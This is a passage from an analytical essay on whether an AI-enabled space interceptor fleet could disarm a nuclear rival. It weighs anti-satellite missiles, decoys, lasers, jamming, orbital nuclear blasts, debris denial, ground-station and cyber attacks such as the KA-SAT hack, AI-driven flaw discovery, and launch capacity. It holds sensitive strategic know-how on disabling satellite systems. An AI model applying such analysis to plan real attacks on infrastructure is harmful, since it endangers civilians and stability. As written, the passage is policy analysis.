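| Only hits before burnout count | $2 million | 1–2% | $0.5 million | 200–400 to 1 |
| Hami fleet at Pimpale's price, in today's money | $0.2 million | 0.4% | $1.2 million | about 40 to 1 |
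| Same fleet, weapon ten times dearer | $0.2 million | 0.4% | $12 million | about 4 to 1 |

Cheap launch alone doesn't overturn the estimate, because launch was only about a third of the interceptor's price. Even Pimpale's very cheap interceptor doesn't change the ratio, because so little of the Hami fleet is within reach at once. AI would presumably make the rival's weapons cheaper too.

Cheap interceptors change the result much more in a slow war of attrition than in a sudden attack. In a war of attrition, the rival shoots down satellites in peacetime and their owner replaces them. Geometry hardly matters then, so the comparison is roughly the cost of one interceptor against the cost of one weapon. In 1990 that still favored the rival by 4 to 1. At Pimpale's price, the owner would pay $200,000 to replace an interceptor that the rival had spent $1.2 million to destroy. Even if this let the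 owner win a war of attrition, it could still lose to a sudden attack.

Speed thought the Soviet Union would be more likely to choose attrition. It could claim self-defense, because the weapons it shot down were designed to disarm it, and it would not have to start a nuclear war. The United States would have few good responses, since it depended more on satellites than the Soviet Union did.

### Can the interceptors defend themselves?

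Gregory Canavan, whose model Lair and colleagues used to size their fleets, argues in *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* (1991) that moderate hardening, maneuver and decoys would turn the cost ratio in the satellites' favor, by 2 to 10 times for older designs and more for Brilliant Pebbles. He compares satellites to the American pilots over Southeast Asia who, once they knew they were under attack, survived by jamming missiles, dropping flares and turning harder than the missiles could.

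*Decoys* benefit most from cheap launch. Suppose an interceptor releases them when it detects an incoming weapon, and the rival can't tell which object is real. Speed estimated that each interceptor would need about 185 decoys of 1 kg for half of the interceptors to survive an attack that costs the rival as much as the interceptors cost their owner. Launching that many decoys for 10,000 interceptors would have cost $27 billion at the time, or about $67 billion in today's money. It would cost about $8 billion at today's Falcon 9 price, and less than $200 million at $100 per kilogram.

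A rival that isn't in a hurry can counter the decoys cheaply. It can fire a dummy, wait for the interceptor to release its decoys, and watch them all for a few weeks. Air resistance slows light objects more than heavy ones, so radar can pick out the interceptor. The rival then fires a real weapon. Decoys therefore protect better against a sudden attack than against a patient one, unless the owner keeps replacing them.

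How well *maneuver* protects a satellite depends on what the rival can track. An anti-satellite weapon with enough fuel could shift its path by 120 km in 100 seconds, but if its own sensors couldn't detect the satellite's move, ground radars would have to direct it. The radars Speed had in mind are huge fixed buildings that a first strike could destroy, which is a weakness in the 40 to 1 argument. The missiles are harder to eliminate. The smallest design in the study weighed about 230 pounds, and a small Soviet truck could carry six air defense missiles nearly twice as heavy. An attacker would have to find the trucks carrying anti-satellite missiles as well as the nuclear launchers.

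The rival also has to fire early, because a small rocket takes about five minutes to reach 500 km. But the weapons aren't nuclear, so a government could let local commanders fire them without waiting for its leaders' approval.

Interceptors could also shoot back, although this is difficult because the weapon's warhead is small and cold once its rocket burns out. Suppose defensive rockets stop 90 percent of incoming weapons, and 90 percent of the rest destroy their target. Each weapon then has a 9 percent chance of destroying an interceptor. The interceptor would have a 39 percent chance of surviving ten weapons and a 6 percent chance of surviving 30.

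Replacing lost satellites takes too long to help during an attack. RFE/RL reports that American commanders want spare satellites "on the shelf ready to launch", and a 2023 exercise set a record for launching one quickly. But even a launch within hours would come too late if the rival needs a gap for only ten minutes. Quick replacement could still make up for losses from months of attrition.

### Stalkers, lasers and jammers

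A co-orbital weapon is a satellite that approaches another satellite to damage it. In October 2026 the US government accused a Russian spacecraft of threatening behavior after it came within a mile of an American spy satellite, according to *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"* (Wilkins, 2026). Canavan considered the most serious weapon based in orbit to be the "space mine", which follows its target and waits for an order to explode.

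Mines suit a few valuable targets better than thousands of cheap ones. Each mine has to reach orbit, so it lacks the weight advantage of a ground-launched missile, and it has to match the orbit of a single satellite. Hundreds of mines shadowing interceptors would also be conspicuous, and the interceptors' owner could destroy them or send up its own escorts. Secure World Foundation reports growing interest in such "bodyguard" satellites.

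A laser beam reaches a satellite almost instantly, but each laser can attack only one satellite at a time. Russia's truck-mounted Peresvet laser dazzles imaging satellites to hide its mobile missiles, and in 2019 its defense minister said that at least five missile divisions had it. Lair and colleagues think Russia could easily use it to damage the sensors of orbiting interceptors. Burning through a satellite takes more energy, which Canavan estimated at about 1 kilojoule per square centimeter, delivered in the roughly 100 seconds that the satellite is overhead. At that rate one laser would need three hours to destroy 110 interceptors, so lasers are much better for attrition than for opening a sudden gap. Dazzling is faster, but both kinds of attack need a clear sky.

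Jamming is the cheapest and most common of these attacks. Secure World Foundation found that only non-destructive methods are being used in current wars, including Iran's spoofing of Starlink with false signals. Jamming or hacking could cut interceptors off from their controllers. Brilliant Pebbles would have avoided much of this problem by finding and tracking missiles on its own after launch. But controllers could not call off interceptors that worked without a radio link, and making the interceptors wait for permission would let a rival stop them by jamming the link.

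### A nuclear explosion in orbit

A single nuclear weapon could damage more satellites than all of these methods. The explosion's flash of X-rays, gamma rays and ultraviolet light damages solar cells and can burn out circuits on satellites with a direct view of it. The explosion also releases charged particles, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them in the Van Allen belts, the zones of natural radiation around the planet. Satellites then absorb a much higher dose of radiation each time they pass through the belts, and this can continue for months.

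The United States saw both effects in July 1962, when its Starfish Prime test exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific. The radiation disabled at least six satellites, a large share of those then working, and the electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, 1,400 km away. *FAQ*, a briefing on Russia's program (Samson, Walton and Brett, 2025), estimates that the trapped particles would take nearly 300 days to clear from low orbit, with the greatest danger in the first 10 to 20 days.

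The first stage's effect on interceptors would depend on their shielding. An explosion 500 km up would be in direct view of satellites at the same height within about 4,500 km, or roughly a tenth of a fleet spread evenly around the Earth. Samson and colleagues say the pulse could severely damage or disable any satellite in view, but Speed calculated that a 200-kiloton explosion would destroy a well-shielded Brilliant Pebble only within 11 km. The effect weakens with the square of distance, so a satellite a thousand times more fragile would be at risk out to about 350 km. Shielding adds weight and cost, so a $100,000 interceptor might not have much.

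The second stage would be slower but harder to withstand. Garretson (2026), in *Resilience from Above*, expects nearly every satellite in low orbit to fail within a week to a month, and argues that a fleet's size protects it against missiles and mines but not against radiation. Experimental radio methods for draining the radiation belts might shorten the dangerous period from a year and a half to several months. In the long term, Garretson proposes building replacement satellites from lunar and asteroid material, but even this optimistic plan would take about a decade.

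A delay of days or weeks would be useless to a rival whose silos were already under attack. The rival would do better to explode the weapon beforehand, when it thought the attacker was nearly ready. The explosion would destroy the rival's own satellites in low orbit and endanger the crews of both space stations, including China's. A country with few satellites, such as North Korea, would lose the least, and it would need only a missile that could carry a warhead a few hundred kilometers up.

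Russia may be preparing to put such a weapon in orbit permanently. In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty, though it had not deployed one. That May, Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, described a suspicious Russian satellite in an orbit no other spacecraft used. Russia had said the satellite was testing electronics, but Stewart said the radiation there was too weak for that. Outside observers identified it as Cosmos 2553, about 2,100 km up. It isn't a live weapon, but American media have reported that it carries a dummy warhead, according to SWP (2025), a German research institute.

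The warnings have become more urgent. In November 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed satellite that could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of others (David (2026), in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Days later, German media said NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch one, called Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. Russia's embassy in Berlin called this unfounded, and German officials would not confirm it, according to Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*

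FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) links the program partly to Golden Dome. Russian military thinkers expect the Pentagon to use large commercial constellations, and ordinary weapons can't destroy thousands of satellites quickly. If that reading is right, building a larger fleet makes a nuclear response more attractive for Russia. The United States doesn't seem ready for such an attack, since a war-gaming report found that it had no tested response to a nuclear explosion in space (Livingstone 2026, *US 'not prepared' to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says*).

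### Closing orbit to new launches

A state with interceptors in orbit could also use them to stop its rivals from launching satellites. Stopping a satellite launch is much easier than stopping a salvo of missiles, because a typical space rocket burns for about eight minutes, compared with about three for a solid-fuel missile, and usually launches alone from a well-known site. An interceptor that set off a minute after liftoff at 4 km per second could travel nearly 1,700 km before the rocket finished burning. By Lair and colleagues' formula, about 40 interceptors would keep an average of one within reach of China's launch site at Jiuquan, compared with 248 for a single missile from Hami. Reliable coverage would take several times as many, but a few hundred interceptors is still a small fleet.

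Such a blockade would prevent a rival from replacing lost satellites or building interceptors of its own. The rival could respond with small solid-fuel rockets that launch from trucks, as some Chinese space rockets already do. These burn faster and could launch from almost anywhere. The rival could also attack the blockading fleet, since a few hundred interceptors are far easier to shoot down than 27,000.

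The main obstacle is political. Destroying a peaceful rocket over the country that launched it would be an act of war, and the blockade would have to continue for years. A rival could also attack the blockading fleet while it was being deployed. Speed suggested that the Soviet Union's most logical strategy might be to shoot down each Brilliant Pebble as soon as it reached orbit, before the fleet could protect itself.

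### Debris as a barrier

A state could also try to close orbit by filling it with debris. Fin Moorhouse examined this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note that presents its own methods as rough. The expected number of destructive collisions for a rocket on its way through low orbit is

$$E = n\sigma vT$$

where *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic meter, *σ* is the rocket's cross-section, *v* is the speed at which it and the fragments meet, and *T* is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is *e*<sup>−*E*</sup>. Today *E* is about one in two million, because the rocket is exposed for only eight minutes or so.

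A runaway chain of collisions between satellites, known as Kessler syndrome, would still let most rockets through. Under pessimistic assumptions, Moorhouse estimates 0.25 expected collisions per launch, so 78 percent of rockets would get through and each successful launch would cost about 28 percent more. Releasing debris on purpose could block more rockets, because the state could choose the most damaging size, grains about a millimeter across. For 60,000 tonnes of grains, Moorhouse's formula gives about ten expected collisions per launch (the note gives 100 because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes), so only one rocket in 22,000 would get through.

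Launching 60,000 tonnes would cost about $60 billion at $1,000 per kilogram. Even so, Moorhouse thinks shielded rockets would probably get through in the end. A thin outer sheet would break up small fragments before they reached the main wall, which would need to be about 0.7 cm thick, slightly thicker than an ordinary rocket tank. If this shielding stopped 99 percent of the fragments, expected collisions would fall from ten to 0.1, and 90 percent of rockets would survive.

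Moorhouse also considers debris as a defense against missiles and finds it implausible, and a rough estimate supports that conclusion. A warhead spends about three times as long as a rocket in the debris but has perhaps a hundredth of the cross-section, so grains from those 60,000 tonnes would hit it about 0.3 times on average. Even if hit, a warhead built to survive reentry might well withstand a one-milligram grain.

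Satellites would take far more damage because they stay in orbit for years. By the same scaling, each would take a dangerous hit more than ten times a day. The debris would spread around the whole planet, so the state that released it would lose its own radar satellites and interceptors as well as its rivals'. Debris therefore can't secure orbital supremacy, but it could appeal to a state that had already lost access to orbit. That state would have to keep replacing the smallest fragments, which fall out of a 500 km orbit within days to months.

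### Blinding a rival's warning satellites

Warning satellites are so few that destroying them would take far fewer weapons than opening a gap among thousands of interceptors. Most such satellites are very high, and a missile from the ground would take hours to reach them. An attacker would do better to place satellites near them beforehand. Chinese satellites already practice close approaches at about 36,000 km, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*

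How much an attacker gains by disabling a rival's warning satellites depends on how the rival's leaders interpret the loss. In the earlier example, the satellites raised the alarm after four minutes, and the rival's missiles were safe after 24 minutes, six minutes before land-based warheads arrived. If the attacker disabled the satellites as it fired and the leaders waited for their radars, the alarm would come after about 15 minutes and the missiles would not be safe until minute 35, five minutes too late. But if the leaders treated the sudden loss of their satellites as the alarm and started deciding at once, the missiles would be safe after 20 minutes, four minutes sooner than if the satellites had been left working.

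Governments would have good reason to treat an attack on their warning satellites as a possible sign of nuclear war. FPRI notes that the Soviet Union developed anti-satellite weapons to threaten America's few warning satellites, so strategists have long associated such an attack with nuclear war. In 2018 the United States said that an attack on its warning systems might lead it to consider using nuclear weapons. According to Canavan, governments assume the worst when they lose the information their satellites provide.

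Leaders might instead hesitate, since satellites also fail by accident and a rule like Russia's or America's would require a second type of sensor to confirm an attack. But an attacker that counted on this hesitation would risk losing its cities. Even if nobody intended a nuclear attack, a state that blinded warning satellites in a conventional war, perhaps because they also tracked its shorter-range missiles, could convince its rival that a first strike had begun.

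## Could the system be disabled through its ground stations and networks?

A rival may not have to reach orbit to stop a satellite fleet. Every fleet depends on a ground segment: the control centers, antennas, networks and user terminals needed to operate and use the satellites. Ourahli (2026), in *The Earth–Space Interface*, points out that attacks on the ground segment are more precise than attacks in orbit, use weapons that are far more common and don't risk damaging the attacker's own satellites.

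### What a constellation needs on the ground

Control centers monitor the satellites' health and keep them from colliding with one another or with debris. SpaceX's fleet of about 10,000 satellites made 207,152 maneuvers to avoid collisions between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Kratos (2026), a supplier of satellite ground systems. That is about one per satellite every nine days, so a fleet could probably go unattended for hours but not weeks.

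Gateway antennas link the satellites to fiber cables on the ground, and network software controls which terminals may connect and where their data goes. A fleet in low orbit needs many gateways because each satellite is in view of a given gateway for only a few minutes at a time. Ourahli sees a paradox in this, since adding satellites makes a fleet harder to destroy in orbit but gives an enemy more targets on the ground.

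| Part | What it does | Most practical attack | When the fleet suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control centers | Steer satellites, relay permission to fire | Missile, cyberattack | Minutes to days |
| Gateway antennas | Carry data up and down | Missile, drone, jamming | At once, but locally |
| Network management | Admits users and routes data | Cyberattack | At once, possibly everywhere |
| User terminals | Connect troops, aircraft and drones | Jamming, cyberattack | At once |
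| Software supply | Delivers updates | Stolen passwords, tampered code | Whenever the intruder chooses |
| Factories and launch sites | Replace old satellites | Sabotage, missile | Months |

Attacks on factories and launch sites work slowly. Interceptors in low orbit last about five years, so halting launches for six months would shrink the fleet by only about a tenth. Such a halt could matter while the owner was still building the fleet, but it wouldn't help a rival whose silos were already under attack.

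### The attack on KA-SAT

The best-documented attack on a ground segment took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. It targeted the network of KA-SAT, a satellite that provides internet access in Europe and the Middle East. Viasat, an American company, had bought the satellite in 2021, but a subsidiary of Eutelsat, the previous owner, still ran the network.

Viasat's security chief described the break-in at a conference in 2023, and The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports the details. At about 5 p.m. on 23 February 2022, hackers began trying to log in to a management center in Turin through its virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect remotely. After several failed attempts, they got in. They reached servers that showed how many modems were online and, a few hours later, another server that sent software updates to the modems.

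According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic at 3:02 a.m. UTC, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Starting at about 4:15 a.m., large numbers of modems across Europe went offline over about 45 minutes. The hackers had used the network's own management commands to overwrite data in the modems' memory, which left them unable to reconnect.

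The attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, including most of those active in Ukraine. Viasat found no damage to the satellite. The modems' electronics were also intact, and a factory reset would restore them, but many owners needed a replacement. Viasat says the network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems.

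Viasat's two accounts of the hack don't fully agree. The 2022 report blamed a wrongly configured VPN device and found no sign that the hackers had used the normal update process. In 2023 the security chief said the hackers had reached the update server, and that Viasat still didn't know how they had first got into the VPN. They hadn't used an unknown software flaw or a default password, and investigators had considered whether an insider helped. The later account is probably more reliable because it followed another year of investigation.

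In May 2022 the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the cyberattack. Blinken (2022), in *Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, said it was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command during the invasion. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* said the Ukrainian military was believed to be the primary target.

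Germany's best-known losses were accidental. The turbine maker Enercon lost its remote link to 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating power, and grid operators could still control them. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, over 95 per cent had been reconnected, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Repairs took that long partly because technicians had to replace hardware on site and many wind farms had no backup link.

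### How much Ukraine lost

The KA-SAT hack is the closest real case to one step in the disarming attack, cutting a rival's satellite links in the first hours of a war. The hackers achieved surprise and hit most of their targets, yet Ukraine's leaders could still command their forces because the army relied mainly on landlines, which still worked. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official who had earlier called the attack a "really huge loss in communications", explained in an interview for Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the army had lost a backup.

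Critics replied that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military answered that the military had too few Viasat modems for the loss to matter much, and that mobile phones never went down. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) also judge that the military effect was limited. Within days Ukraine was receiving Starlink terminals, which later helped it coordinate drone strikes.

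This is good evidence that missile silos with buried cables would survive such an attack. It is weaker evidence about mobile launchers, whose crews have no landline in a forest and can't wait days for new terminals. But KA-SAT was a commercial service, and the hackers didn't have to break into a military network designed for nuclear war.

### Starlink under jamming

Starlink has held up better than KA-SAT, partly because SpaceX can change its software quickly. In April 2022 Dave Tremper, a Pentagon official who worked on electronic warfare, said SpaceX had changed Starlink's code and defeated a Russian jamming attempt within a day. But in May 2024 Ukrainian soldiers told The New York Times that new Russian jamming had badly slowed their connections during an offensive near Kharkiv. No publicly known cyberattack has taken down the whole network.

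Starlink faced another test in January 2026, when Iran's government tried to cut off protesters. Jammers drowned out the terminals' radio signals, and false GPS signals corrupted the location data that terminals need to aim at satellites. In parts of Tehran, up to 40 percent of data packets were lost, according to the rights group Filter.Watch (cited in Euronews 2026). A Starlink user group said that work with SpaceX's engineers cut losses in the city from about 35 percent to 10 percent (post translated in Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks*).

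Iran did more damage after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* reports that Iran disrupted Starlink connections in the region by up to 80 percent between then and the end of April. That figure is a peak, and this kind of jamming affects only terminals near the jammer. In a disarming attack, the terminals most at risk would be those on drones and aircraft hunting for mobile launchers, because they would have to fly near the rival's jammers.

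### Missiles and drones against antennas

The wars of 2026 have shown how easily an enemy can hit a fixed antenna. Early in the Iran war, Iranian strikes destroyed large American satellite terminals at the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain, though how much this hindered operations was unclear, according to The Space Review. On 9 March a Hezbollah missile hit a commercial ground station in Israel owned by the satellite operator SES. Fabian's *IDF* (2026) reports that Israeli defenses failed to intercept the missile and that no sirens sounded.

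Clémence Poirier, a researcher at ETH Zurich, concludes in Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) that physical strikes remain the most effective way to disrupt space services. Poirier counted at least 25 cyber operations against the space sector in the war's first two months. All the identified attacks came through ground systems or office networks, and none seems to have affected a satellite. SpaceNews' *Ground station operators grapple with military targeting* reports that the strike on the SES station damaged only part of the antenna field, so Poirier's description of the station as destroyed looks too strong.

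Ukraine has hit Russian sites much farther from the front. On 22 June its drones struck the Dubna satellite center near Moscow, more than 500 km from the border. Ukraine's general staff said the drones hit a 32-meter antenna and a main building (*Attack on Dubna Space Communications Center*, 2026). The center's operator confirmed the attack but said broadcasts and communications were not interrupted (Meduza, *Ukrainian forces strike space communications center outside Moscow*, 2026). Ukraine struck Dubna again eight days later. President Zelenskyy said his forces had by then reached four such centers (ABC News, *Ukraine hits Moscow satellite center in large overnight drone attack*, 2026).

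Both governments have reasons to distort the facts, but their statements are compatible. An operator that loses an antenna can often move its traffic to another site. A rival would therefore have to hit many stations at about the same time, and many of an American fleet's stations would be in the United States. China or Russia could reach them with long-range missiles, but those might take half an hour to arrive and could look like the start of a nuclear war. Saboteurs or smuggled drones would be faster if they were already in place, although the FBI might find them before they attacked.

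### Doing without the ground

Laser links let satellites pass data to one another, so a satellite doesn't need a ground station nearby. A disarming system could hardly work without them or some other relay in space. A satellite 500 km above Hami can reach antennas within about 1,560 km, assuming it must be at least 10 degrees above their horizon. South Korea is some 2,900 km away. Without a relay, a radar satellite that spotted a launcher near Hami would have to fly for several minutes before it could send the data to a friendly station. A laser link could relay the data in a fraction of a second, and Chinese radio jammers couldn't block the beam.

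With laser links, any surviving station could send an order to the whole fleet. Suppose the owner has 100 small stations and a rival has a 90 percent chance of knocking out each one, independently of the others. The chance that it knocks out all of them is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

or about one in 38,000. A single small station couldn't carry radar images from hundreds of satellites, but an order to fire is a very short message.

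Satellites can also process images on board and send down only the results. A radar image can take up gigabytes, while the coordinates of 1,000 suspected launchers fit in less than 100 kilobytes. But analysts on the ground would no longer see the image, so they couldn't spot decoys that had fooled the satellite's software.

An operator can also rent antennas from a company that runs them around the world, and control its satellites through that company's cloud network. This gives it many more sites, and it doesn't have to defend them. But Poirier warns that the provider, or its government, could cut off access in a political dispute. Ourahli adds that intruders in a shared network might send false commands or tamper with timing signals. A military could build its own stations instead, but it would have to pay for and guard them all.

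### One fault in every satellite

On 24 July 2025, Starlink users around the world lost service for about two and a half hours. SpaceX said that key software in its core network had failed. Starlink then had more than 6 million users in some 140 countries (The Star, *Elon Musk's Starlink network suffers rare global outage*, 2025) and about 8,000 satellites. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) traced the pattern of the outage to a centralized control plane, the part of a network that decides how data should travel. Having thousands of satellites and many ground stations did not prevent the outage, because they all depended on the same software.

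An outage that long would be 15 times as long as the ten-minute gap a rival needs over its missiles. But an attacker would wait for an accidental outage to end, so the rival would have to cause an outage itself within minutes of detecting the attack. The KA-SAT hackers needed about 12 hours from their first login attempts to the mass loss of modems, so a rival would already need to be inside the network with malware ready to run.

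Autonomous interceptors like Brilliant Pebbles could keep working through an outage on the ground. But they would all run the same software, and their owner would need some way to update it. If there were a 1 percent chance that one flaw disabled them all, that risk would be nearly 400 times the one-in-38,000 chance of losing all 100 stations.

The owner could reduce this risk by running different software on different satellites. With three independently written versions, a flaw in one would disable only a third of the fleet. To keep full coverage after such a loss, the fleet sized for China's silos at Hami would need to grow from 27,300 interceptors to about 41,000. Independent teams tend to make some of the same mistakes, though, and all three versions might run on the same purchased chips or contain the same open-source code.

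Software updates involve a similar trade-off. Sending a fix to every satellite at once is the fastest way to counter new jamming, but a faulty or malicious update would also reach every satellite. Testing the update on a few satellites first is safer but leaves the rest exposed to the jamming for longer.

### Whom AI favors in the search for flaws

AI can help both sides find flaws in this software, but the owner starts with an advantage because it has the source code. It can use its best models to find and repair flaws before launch, while a rival has to steal the code or study the system from outside. Ourahli reports that hackers who broke into the European Space Agency's systems in January 2026 took 200 gigabytes of data, including source code.

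In late 2026, AI was finding flaws faster than people could fix them. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Companies that control their own software can move faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. A satellite operator that writes its own code would be closer to Microsoft's position, but its ground stations also run on other companies' equipment.

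AI is helping attackers too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, CyberScoop reported. The agency described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Kratos similarly describes AI's role in 2026 as speeding up attackers' work rather than attacking on its own. It also expects AI to help defenders of space systems find flaws and unusual activity sooner.

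Even a large lead in AI might leave enough flaws for a weaker rival to exploit. Suppose a satellite network starts with 1,000 serious flaws and its owner's AI removes 99 percent of them. If a rival's weaker AI has a 10 percent chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If the owner removed 99.9 percent, the rival's chance would fall to 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a lead in AI could make the network much more secure without making it secure enough for its owner to risk losing cities if it failed.

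Many break-ins don't require a software flaw. The KA-SAT hackers got in through a login and then used legitimate commands. Kratos reports that North Korean workers have taken jobs at Western aerospace and defense companies under false identities, which could give them access to sensitive systems. AI could help by flagging unusual behavior, such as an administrator sending the same command to thousands of modems at 4 a.m. But it would have to distinguish real emergencies from fake ones, and blocking a genuine order during a nuclear attack could be as harmful as obeying a false one.

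A rival's malware attack would be as hard to rehearse as an attack on nuclear command, so malware would be a poor replacement for missiles that can survive a first strike. It could still deter the fleet's owner from attacking, because the owner would first have to be confident that its engineers had found all the malware.

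## Could it be built before rivals respond?

Besides hiding malware, a rival could prepare other defenses while an attacker was building satellites and interceptors. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether progress in AI turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, there will be a dangerous period.

Suppose a state gains a usable lead in AI and needs *B* years from then to field a working disarming system. Its rival notices after *D* years and needs *R* more to make sure that its retaliation would get through. The attacker then has a window, in years, of

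$$W = D + R - B$$

If *B* is four years, *D* is one and *R* is two, the rival is safe a year before the system is ready. If the rival instead takes three years to notice, the attacker has a one-year window, and would spend part of it checking that the system worked.

*D* can also be negative, because a rival may start before the attacker has any lead. China began digging its new silo fields in 2020, almost five years before President Trump ordered Golden Dome.

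Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani don't quantify either speed. They expect threatened states to keep up in most cases, because protecting the arsenal is a top priority for any nuclear power and many countermeasures are low-tech. Pimpale estimates that breakout would take two to five years once the attacker has a sufficient AI lead, assuming it keeps outpacing the rival's countermeasures.

The low end of that range, two years, is hard to reconcile with Pimpale's separate estimate that missile defenses alone would take three to five years to build. It would be enough only if the state had begun building interceptors before it had the AI lead, or if it attacked without them.

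It is also unclear how big a "sufficient" lead is. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, which is 12 to 19 percent of a three-to-five-year construction period. With a lead that short, China would match the AI that designed the interceptors long before the last of them reached orbit. The argument therefore works only if the lead grows. Pimpale thinks it could, since better AI speeds up AI research and governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies.

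### The AI may be ready before the factories

Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038, when AI can do most programming and almost all routine office work. Those dates already look too late for programming. Pimpale wrote in 2026 that AI could complete one-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability, and expected it to manage tasks that take several days in the early 2030s.

In November the nonprofit evaluator METR published new measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The update found some abilities still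 growing exponentially. If the length of tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability doubled every four months, it would grow from one hour to 24 hours in about a year and a half.

The models were weaker at tasks that called for judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Weapons programs depend heavily on such judgment, for instance to guess which decoys a rival is holding back.

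AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined research at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and gave a central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. At double the pace, a seven-month lead equals 14 months of progress at the earlier rate.

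In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

Faster AI progress would not get rocket factories built sooner. If the AI that Pimpale describes arrived in 2029 instead of 2035, the state that had it would have six years' less progress in launch, satellites and manufacturing to build on. The race would start earlier, but construction would probably take up a larger share of the time after that.

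### Eleven hundred rocket loads

The fleet sized for China's silo field at Hami would have 27,300 interceptors weighing 715 kg each, or about 19,500 tonnes in all. Lair and colleagues put the load of a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, at 17.5 tonnes, so launching the fleet would take about 1,100 flights. The Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025. Even if every flight had been full, they would have carried about 2,900 tonnes, or 15 percent of the fleet.

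Just replacing the roughly 5,500 interceptors lost each year would take more than 220 Falcon 9 launches, which is more launches than SpaceX made in 2025.

SpaceX launched 3,180 Starlink satellites in 2025 and 1,589 in the first half of 2026, 7 percent more than in the same months of 2025 (Forrester, 2026, *SpaceX*). If it launched 3,180 interceptors a year instead, and each lasted five years, the fleet would stop growing at 15,900, because as many would then be coming down as going up. The United States would never reach 27,300 interceptors at that rate.

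If refueling the interceptors in orbit doubled their life to ten years, the ceiling would rise to 31,800. But Lair and colleagues doubt that refueling makes sense for thousands of interchangeable satellites, since it would require thousands of dockings and make each interceptor more expensive. Other parts would still wear out.

Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, could remove the launch limit if it becomes cheap to reuse. Its record in the second half of 2026 is promising but short:

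- In July, on its 13th flight, it released working Starlink satellites of a new, larger type for the first time, as Boyle (2026), in *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*, reported.
- On 28 September it reached orbit for the first time. One engine shut down early, and SpaceX briefly announced that it would not try for orbit, according to Foust (2026), in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*.
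- On 13 November it released 26 satellites in orbit, but the booster missed its planned return to the launch tower and came down in the Gulf of Mexico (Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) has the details). The next day the tower caught the upper stage, a first, as Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reported.

Forrester says Starship can carry around 100 satellites. At 100 interceptors a flight, the Hami fleet would need 273 flights, plus 55 a year for replacements. Starship has been flying about once every eight weeks, and at that rate 273 flights would take 42 years. At two flights a week, they would take a little over two and a half years. SpaceX would also have to give up other uses of Starship, since Lair and colleagues expect Starlink and data centers in space to take most of its capacity.

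Pimpale's fleet of 100,000 interceptors would be even harder to build. Completing it in three to five years would mean launching 20,000 to 33,000 interceptors a year, six to ten times the number of satellites SpaceX launched in 2025.

China would have further to go. It attempted just over 90 orbital launches in 2025, and at the end of that year its two main broadband constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, had fewer than 300 satellites between them. To disarm the United States, China would have to increase its launch rate many times over, and other countries would see the buildup.

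A smaller fleet could be launched much faster. The American Physical Society panel's 3,600 interceptors, for missiles launched one at a time after a strike, would weigh 715 kg each and fill about 150 Falcon 9s. SpaceX launched nearly 3,600 satellites in 2025, so launch capacity doesn't rule out a system that relies on the strike to destroy most of the missiles.

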